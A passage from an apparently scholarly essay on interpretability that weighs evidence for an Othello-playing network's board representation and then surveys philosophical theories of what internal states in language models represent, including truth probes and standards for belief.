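
| Edit | No edit | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's owner after move 30 | 1.99 | not reported | 0.11 |

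The errors come in pairs, because every illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one. So an average of 0.10 means the predictions matched the edited board perfectly in at least 95% of cases. Erasing a disc works even better, but it is weaker evidence of a learned world model because the list of moves already shows which squares are empty.

The effects are also specific. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the examples they show, the squares with the largest effects were the ones that made the move legal.

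The result holds in other networks. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on Othello and on variants of it, including one in which enclosed discs disappear instead of changing colour. In a network trained on both games, directions learned from ordinary Othello changed the predicted moves in the variant nearly as well as directions learned from the variant itself. They trained another network on ordinary Othello and a version with the tokens for the squares scrambled. After a single rotation, the network's activations on ordinary games produced nearly perfect predictions for the scrambled version. This is good evidence against the rival explanation that the directions track particular move tokens. Chawla and colleagues caution that editing all eight layers at once may be a stronger intervention than necessary.

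Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once and still found almost no errors. However, they tuned the editing strengths separately on each test case, so their error counts are probably too low.

### Boards that no game reaches

Li and colleagues ran their intervention on two sets of 1,000 cases. In the first set, the edited boards could occur in a legal game, and the average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12. In the second set, they could not, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

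They consider the second set a stricter test because these boards can't have occurred in training, so a network couldn't rely on having memorised which moves follow which boards. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also recommend testing causal claims on activations that ordinary inputs don't produce.

But a claim about normal operation concerns the states the network ordinarily reaches. Success on an impossible board is evidence of how generally the later layers can apply the rules, not of what they do in an ordinary game. The set of reachable boards is therefore more relevant to the claim in the table. Even an edit that targets a reachable board may take the activation outside its natural range, because the activation still contains traces of the actual moves, which contradict the edited board. Lee and colleagues excluded target boards with disconnected groups of discs, but this does not restrict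 the activation.

A dormant pathway is a less likely explanation here than in the experiments with "is" and "are". There, a pathway could easily produce the expected answer by favouring one of two verbs, but to produce the right moves on a thousand different boards, it would need to contain much of the game's logic. Still, the published error counts can't rule it out. The clamping test could help, and so could a simpler experiment. Different orders of moves sometimes lead to the same board, so a researcher could swap the natural activations from two such games and check that the predicted moves stay the same.

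### Shortcuts and piecemeal rules

If the network always worked out legal moves from a finished board, the board should be readable in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the correct moves sometimes appeared before the correct board, and that this became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern held even when they checked only the squares that make the moves legal. As the board fills up, most empty squares become legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. The edits after move 30 still worked, which suggests that the network uses the board alongside such shortcuts. The board therefore affects the network's moves but probably doesn't fully determine them.

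The network is also less reliable late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. The 0.01% error rate counts only the top prediction and averages over whole games. The probes also become less accurate late in the game. If errors were independent, even a probe with an overall accuracy of 99.6% per square would get all 64 squares right in only about 77% of positions (0.996⁶⁴).

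Other studies suggest that the network relies on many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong and other parts of the network must correct it.

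Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron and found that 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer closely followed a simple rule. They then switched off the neurons that detect a given pattern of discs, such as a diagonal that makes a move legal. For squares outside the central area, when that pattern made the move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe, but the small effect suggests that other mechanisms also contribute.

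This evidence is compatible with a board representation, though it is sometimes presented as an alternative to one. The decision trees take the states of squares as input, and they worked about as well when Singh and colleagues gave them the probes' readings instead of the true board. The network may use local rules both to compute the board and to turn the board into moves. Such rules make the network more likely to fail in unusual positions, where a rule that is usually right gives the wrong answer.

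### Does the network use the board for new tasks?

The strongest challenge comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They argue that a probe can't show which of the many things readable from a network's activations it relies on, and they test instead how the network generalises. They give every possible board a random label of 0 or 1, train the network further on a small number of labelled games, and examine its predictions m̂ on new ones. A network that generalises from the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same board, and should often treat them differently if they don't. The two measures are

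R-IB = P(m̂(x) = m̂(x′) | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(m̂(x) = m̂(x′) | different boards)

IB stands for inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. In the published scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Not trained on Othello first | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Learning Othello made the transformer worse at distinguishing different boards and no more consistent about identical ones. Every type of network that Vafa and colleagues tested was more likely to confuse two boards if the boards allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one type, Mamba, to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They conclude that such networks recover only "enough of" the board to find legal moves.

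This is good evidence that learning Othello doesn't make a network generalise from the board, but weaker evidence about what the original network represents. Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks, whose top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original. Further training also changes the network, which may learn the new labels in a different way. And a linear probe could hardly read 99.6% of all squares from the original network's activations if they contained only the information that legal moves require.

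In a similar dispute about a network trained on taxi routes, evidence from behaviour and evidence from internal states supported very different conclusions. Vafa and colleagues concluded in 2024, from the network's behaviour, that it was far from recovering the map of New York. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the internal states of a version trained on random routes and found a highly faithful map of Manhattan. The map didn't fully explain how the network navigates, so finding it didn't settle the question either.

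How well the claim holds also depends on the training data. Li and colleagues trained a second network on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games and held out the rest. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Vafa's group that a network trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have this problem.

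### The verdict

| Check | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read the board? | Linear probe right on 99.6% of squares | Done |
| Does an untrained network do as well? | Nonlinear error of 26.2%, against 1.7% after training | Done for black and white; weak for "mine" and "yours" |
| Could memorised games explain the predictions? | 0.02% illegal after removing one opening from training | Done |
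| Is the board readable throughout the game? | Accuracy falls near the end | Done for random games |
| Do edits change the predicted moves? | 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without an edit | Done |
| Does the result hold in other networks? | Yes, including for variants of the game | Done |
| Do edits keep the network in its natural range? | No clamping test or swap between natural activations | Not done |
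| Would the same search support a false hypothesis? | No test with deliberately wrong rules | Not done |
| Does the board alone determine the moves? | Late in the game, moves can appear before the board | Disputed |
| Does the network generalise from the board? | Little sign of it in similar networks | Disputed |

The strongest claim these results support is that the network trained on random legal games linearly encodes, in the activations of its middle and later layers, whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours", and uses this information, alongside simpler rules, to predict legal moves. The encoding has few errors until late in the game.

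## What reliability and causal tests leave undecided about content

Even if the missing checks on the Othello network all supported the claim, a researcher could still describe the state in two ways. It might stand for a disc that belongs to the player to move, or for a disc of the colour that can close off a line on the next move. Under the rules of Othello these are always the same discs, so no probe or edit can distinguish between the two descriptions.

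More generally, let F and G be two features and let D be the inputs that a model meets in normal operation. If

F(x) = G(x) for every x in D, then I(F; h) = I(G; h)

If features F and G are present in exactly the same tested inputs, a probe for F is equally a probe for G, with the same accuracy and AUROC. Interventions don't separate the two either, because moving an activation from its usual value for F to its usual value for not-F is the same edit as moving it from its usual value for G to its usual value for not-G. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, calls this the content determination problem: given that a state represents something, what determines which feature it represents?

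### A frog, and a state that might mean "true"

Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with a frog that snaps its tongue at flies, but also at other small dark moving things, such as a pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. In a pond, nearly all such things are flies. The brain state that triggers the snap therefore tracks flies, food and small dark moving things about equally well, and it triggers the snap whichever of these it represents.

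Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model along which true statements score high, and steering along it changes the model's answers. The direction might represent "true", "likely to be asserted here", or "believed by the current persona". All three usually coincide when a helpful assistant answers questions about settled facts, but they differ in role-play, as the experiments with lie detectors showed. The table gives invented contexts for the sentence "The Moon landing was real".

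| Speaker | True | Likely to be asserted | Believed by the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conspiracy theorist among friends | Yes | No | No |
| Conspiracy theorist at a job interview with NASA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Historian humouring a conspiracy theorist | Yes | No | Yes |

A contrast set like this, with some false sentences added, would show which column the state follows. But if it follows the first column everywhere except among the conspiracy theorist's friends, the scores are the same whether the state represents truth and errs in an unusual setting or represents a more complicated feature without error.

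### Millikan, Neander and Shea on normal conditions

Teleological (or teleosemantic) theories of content rely on the philosophers' sense of normal operation. On these theories, a state's function determines which of its responses are errors. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping blood is why animals have hearts. Similarly, a state can have the function of tracking a feature even when it fails to do so.

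The theories disagree about where to look for the function. Harding contrasts accounts that emphasise the consumer of a state, such as Ruth Millikan's, with those that emphasise its producer, such as Karen Neander's. The consumer is whatever uses the state, which in the frog is the machinery for snapping and swallowing. This machinery benefits the frog only if there is food in front of it, so on a consumer account the state means something like "food here". The producer is the frog's visual system, which responds to size, darkness and movement. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Neander's treatment of a similar case, the toad. On her account, natural selection favoured the toad's perceptual state because it helped toads catch flies, but the state's function is to respond to small, dark, moving objects, so it represents those objects.

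In Nicholas Shea's theory, a state represents whichever of its correlates explains success at a task. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a task is an outcome stabilised by natural selection, learning from feedback, or its contribution to keeping the organism alive. For example, frogs kept their habit of snapping because the things they snapped at tended to be flies, or at least nutritious, not because those things were small and black.

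For Millikan and Shea, the frog's state is therefore false when a pellet triggers it, because there is no food. For Neander it is true, because the pellet is small, dark and moving, and the frog has merely been unlucky. All three count it as an error if a nerve misfires and triggers the state when nothing is there. Harding draws the same distinction for neural networks, between cases where the upstream part of a network produces the wrong activation and cases where nothing malfunctions but the inputs have changed. Philosophers who side with Neander usually deny that the second kind of case is misrepresentation.

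The difference also applies to grammatical number. Suppose a model's early layers judge the subject's number mainly by whether the noun ends in "s". This worked for nearly all the training text, but the model now writes "The lens near the cabinet are". The later layers need the subject's number to choose a verb, so on a consumer account the state misrepresents "lens" as plural. It does on Shea's account too, because the state's correlation with number explains why verb agreement succeeded in training. On a producer account, the state may mean only "ends in s", in which case it is correct and the fault lies in how the later layers rely on it. All three accounts describe the same mechanism, and a developer would repair it in the same way under any of them.

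### What a state in a language model is for

Training plays the role of natural selection in these accounts, but most language models go through several kinds of training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and the training process adjusts its weights according to the probability it gave the actual next token. This can favor predicting a false sentence if people often write it. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward.

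Williams argues that pre-training and human feedback give a model different tasks. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is now wrong as an answer to a question about Poland, but still right as a prediction of what people write. Williams holds that the second standard applies to a model that has only been pre-trained. After human feedback, truth matters too, because the truth of earlier answers helped determine which behaviors the model kept.

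In a model that has only been through pre-training, the history of training favours reading the state that might mean "true" as "likely to be asserted". Later training on human ratings strengthens the case for "true", but this inference is less secure. Raters reward what they take to be true, so a falsehood that they all believe earns the same reward as a fact. "True" and "accepted by the raters" therefore differ only where the raters are wrong, and in those cases the history of training favours "accepted by the raters". Training on problems with automatically checked answers would weaken the case for that reading, but only in subjects where such checks exist.

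Harding adds other complications. People often want to explain a model's performance on tasks it was not explicitly optimised for, and it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count as a stabilising process. Selection also acts on whole models, since the less successful ones soon fall out of use. None of the three theories provides a rule for ranking these processes, so a claim that appeals to a state's function should name the stage of training that supposedly supplied it. Running the same contrast set before and after fine-tuning can provide some evidence. If the state follows likelihood before and truth after, fine-tuning has probably reshaped it.

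### Content from causal role

Another approach assigns content to a state based on the part it plays in the algorithm that the network implements. Geiger, Harding and Icard use the task with two pairs of objects, and imagine a child who sees two black diamonds and two smiling faces. In the simplest algorithm, one variable records whether the two faces have the same expression, and the final step compares it with the corresponding variable for the diamonds. A state in a child's brain or in a neural network that plays the same part as the first variable inherits its content, "these two faces have the same expression".

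Comparing a network with an algorithm gives a definite answer about misrepresentation only if something has already settled which algorithm is the right one. Suppose that a network handles every pair correctly except for one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. Compared with the simple algorithm, it has misrepresented that pair. But a second algorithm, whose variable means "same expression, or this particular pair", matches the network exactly, and compared with that algorithm the network made no error. The second algorithm also fits the strict definition of implementation better. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest reasons for preferring the first: it is simpler, it may predict better, and the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. These are good reasons, but they don't come from the interchange interventions that matched the network to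 an algorithm. The answer also depends on the choice of alignment map, because with no limit on the map, any algorithm for the task can be made to fit.

The account also assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content. That is reasonable for a child looking at faces, but a language model's inputs are words, and a role defined entirely by relations between words may never connect to the things the words are about. Harding notes that defenders of causal-role theories either add a separate account of reference or let the role extend beyond the model into its surroundings.

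### Content from structure

A map represents a city because the relations between points on the map match the relations between places in the city. Structural theories extend this idea to internal states. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are neurons that are each most active in one location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so the pattern of activity corresponds to the layout of the rat's surroundings. Williams describes similar findings in language models. In BERT and two related models, for example, the names of similar colours produced similar activations, although the match with human colour perception was modest.

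Structural theories look promising for language models because two structures can match without any contact between them, but this also makes matches easy to find. Distances between states of a frog's brain might correspond to distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that several different sets of things can share one structure, so structure alone can't determine which of them a state refers to.

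Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the internal states, and success at the task must depend on how well those relations match the relations in the world. An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provides some evidence for the first condition. They extracted the vector that certain layers added when a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland. Adding the same vector in runs about China or Somalia moved the model towards "Beijing" or "Mogadishu". The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, the model was using a consistent relation between countries and capitals. Whether this relation is between places or between their names falls under the second condition.

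### Words or the world

Bender and Koller gave the best-known argument that it could only be names. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually takes the place of one speaker. It can send a plausible reply to a message about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the word with coconuts. They argue that a model trained only on text is in the same position. The colour findings don't refute this, because people use the words for similar colours in similar ways. A model that had learned only those patterns of use would also show a match with the colours themselves.

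Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped. A model might likewise track facts about the world because this is a good way to predict text. In Williams's example, a model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography could start from the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from them. The reply defeats the claim that a text-based model can't represent the world, but it doesn't show that any particular model does.

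Others appeal to language to explain what a model's states represent. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* mentions the view that models inherit the meanings of the words they use, much as a person can refer to a distant city by using its name. Another suggestion is that a model's states correlate with the word "coconut", which in turn correlates with coconuts. Williams doubts that the word and the fruit correlate strongly enough, since people often talk about things that are absent, imaginary or in the past.

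For particular cases, Williams proposes an experiment using examples where the facts differ from patterns of word use. People probably mention Sydney more often than Canberra in connection with Australia, for example, and Lagos more often than Abuja in connection with Nigeria. A researcher would adjust the activations at one layer to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match word use more closely, and compare how much each change helped the model. A change helps a model that has only been pre-trained if it makes the model's text predictions more accurate, and helps a model also trained with human feedback if it makes the model's answers more truthful.

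Chen and colleagues have done something close to half of this. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two models' activations, then pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates. The models became clearly worse at naming the city's country. Pushing towards the true coordinates helped only a little. Williams points out that the team made no comparable edits to the patterns of word use, and that they scored answers by whether they were true, although neither model had been trained on human feedback. The result is good evidence that the models used the direction the probes found, but it doesn't establish that the direction stood for places.

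### Four standards for belief

Researchers who look for truth inside a model often want to know what the model believes. Saying that it believes something is a stronger claim than saying that one of its states tracks truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should meet four standards, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires that the state usually be right on questions to which the model should know the answer. Most of a model's beliefs must be true if they are to explain why it performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one first assumes that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. As with truth probes, the test questions must have settled answers, so accuracy alone can't separate truth from accepted opinion. The test can't use claims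 such as "Humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although these are the kind of claims about which one would most like to know what a model believes.

Coherence requires the state to behave consistently across related sentences. It should give the same value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", stay consistent when sentences are combined, and give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. This also helps to rule out the possibility that the state tracks how likely a statement is to be asserted, since people hardly ever assert either one and those likelihoods would add up to far less than 1. But coherence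 alone can't show that the state tracks truth, because a state that tracked what most people in the West believe, or what is true in some consistent imaginary world, could also be coherent.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, a probe trained on settled questions would give no evidence about open ones. A state that tracked sentence length would be uniform, so this standard can't identify beliefs by itself either. Some evidence also suggests that models don't meet it. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a practical requirement, one that better tools might show is met even where a single linear direction fails.

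Use requires that the model rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Suppose the prompt describes someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. This is generally harder to test than the use of grammatical number, where the researcher knows which verb should change. True beliefs help a model whether it is informing its users or deceiving them, but they lead to opposite answers in the two cases, so the researcher has to understand what the model is doing overall. Also, many states that affect the output, such as grammatical number, are not beliefs.

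The four standards rule out more alternatives together than they do separately. "True in the Harry Potter books" fails on accuracy, and "likely to be asserted" has trouble with coherence. However, "believed by the helpful assistant persona" could pass all four in ordinary conversations, because that persona is mostly accurate, fairly consistent, and relevant to almost every answer. To exclude it, a researcher would have to test the state while the model plays a different persona. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that no current model may have a state that meets their standards. They also leave undecided how stable a belief should be over time. This matters in long conversations, where Lampinen and colleagues saw probe readings reverse.

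### Must a representation be able to misrepresent?

One of Harding's criteria is that misrepresentation must be possible, because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Wu also requires that the system's own organisation register the failure, so an outside observer's judgement that something went wrong is not enough. A frog that spits out a pellet and snaps at fewer pellets afterwards would have a better claim to meet this condition than one that swallows it and goes on snapping.

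Others think the criterion isn't needed as a separate test of individual states. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant, since any state that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* treats it as a test for theories of content. A theory that made error impossible would be inadequate, but the mere possibility of error doesn't help determine what a given state means.

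Yetman rejects the criterion outright. Besides the maps of Toronto, he cites knowledge, a representational state that can't be false because nobody can know something untrue. This argument is weaker than the one about maps, because whether a state counts as knowledge depends partly on the world. If the world had been different, the same internal state could have been a false belief.

The best reason to keep the criterion is that it requires a researcher to say which responses are mistakes. Otherwise she can always protect her claim by widening it. If a state that she says tracks plural nouns also responds to "lens", she can say it tracks words that are "plural, or singular and ending in s". If she can keep doing this, no result can count against her claim. But the criterion doesn't tell her which responses to count as mistakes. To decide that, she needs a theory of content or a practical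 reason to prefer one description.

### What further experiments could settle

Many disputes about content can be settled with better inputs alone. If two descriptions of an internal state disagree on some sentences, and those sentences occur in ordinary text or a researcher can write them, a contrast set will show which description the state follows. For example, it can distinguish a state that tracks whether a statement is true from one that tracks whether the current persona believes it. It can also distinguish grammatical number from quantity, since "the scissors" is grammatically plural but can refer to a single object.

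Everyone already agrees on how the frog responds to a pellet, but the accounts disagree about whether that response is a mistake. Testing more pellets would only show in finer detail what triggers the state. Evidence about the state's history is more relevant, and it is easier to obtain for neural networks than for frogs. A researcher can search the training data for cases in which the candidate contents, such as "true" and "widely believed", differ. She can also train new copies of a small model on data in which they differ, to find out which one the state learns to follow. This would show which correlation training rewards, although someone who rejects Shea's or Millikan's theory could accept the result and still disagree about the content.

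In other cases, no experiment on the model could settle what a state represents. The two descriptions of an Othello disc agree in every legal position. A more extreme case is Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about water, which *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* applies to AI. The thought experiment involves a planet like Earth where the lakes are filled with a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. If two models were trained identically on the same texts, one on each planet, their weights and activations would be the same. Yet on the most popular theories of content, their states for "water" would refer to different substances. The paper suggests describing what the two models share, with a phrase such as "the clear liquid around here", which loses little of the explanation.

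### When the difference matters in practice

An engineer could reply that none of this affects her work, because editing the Othello network's state for a disc makes the same new moves likely under either description. Geiger, Harding and Icard largely agree about control. For a single system with a fixed set of inputs, they find it hard to see what more an explanation could need than a mapping that correctly predicts the effect of every intervention.

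But researchers are seldom in that position. They observe a small sample of a model's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after further training, and the tasks rarely have exact boundaries. Suppose the child who compared diamonds and faces now sees a pair of arrows. Her state for the second pair could have meant "same" or only "same expression", and both descriptions fit all the earlier evidence equally well. If it meant "same", and she can tell up from down, she should succeed immediately. If it meant only "same expression", she may fail. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which locating a model's causal variables helped predict its behaviour on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

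While a model answers factual questions as an assistant, its developers may not need to know whether a lie detector tracks "true" or "believed by the assistant". They do need to know before they offer role-play or use the model on subjects where the assistant is often wrong. Until a test has separated the two descriptions, an honest report gives both, along with the conditions under which they would diverge. Further training is the hardest condition to prepare for, because it can change both the inputs the model receives and the feature its internal state tracks.
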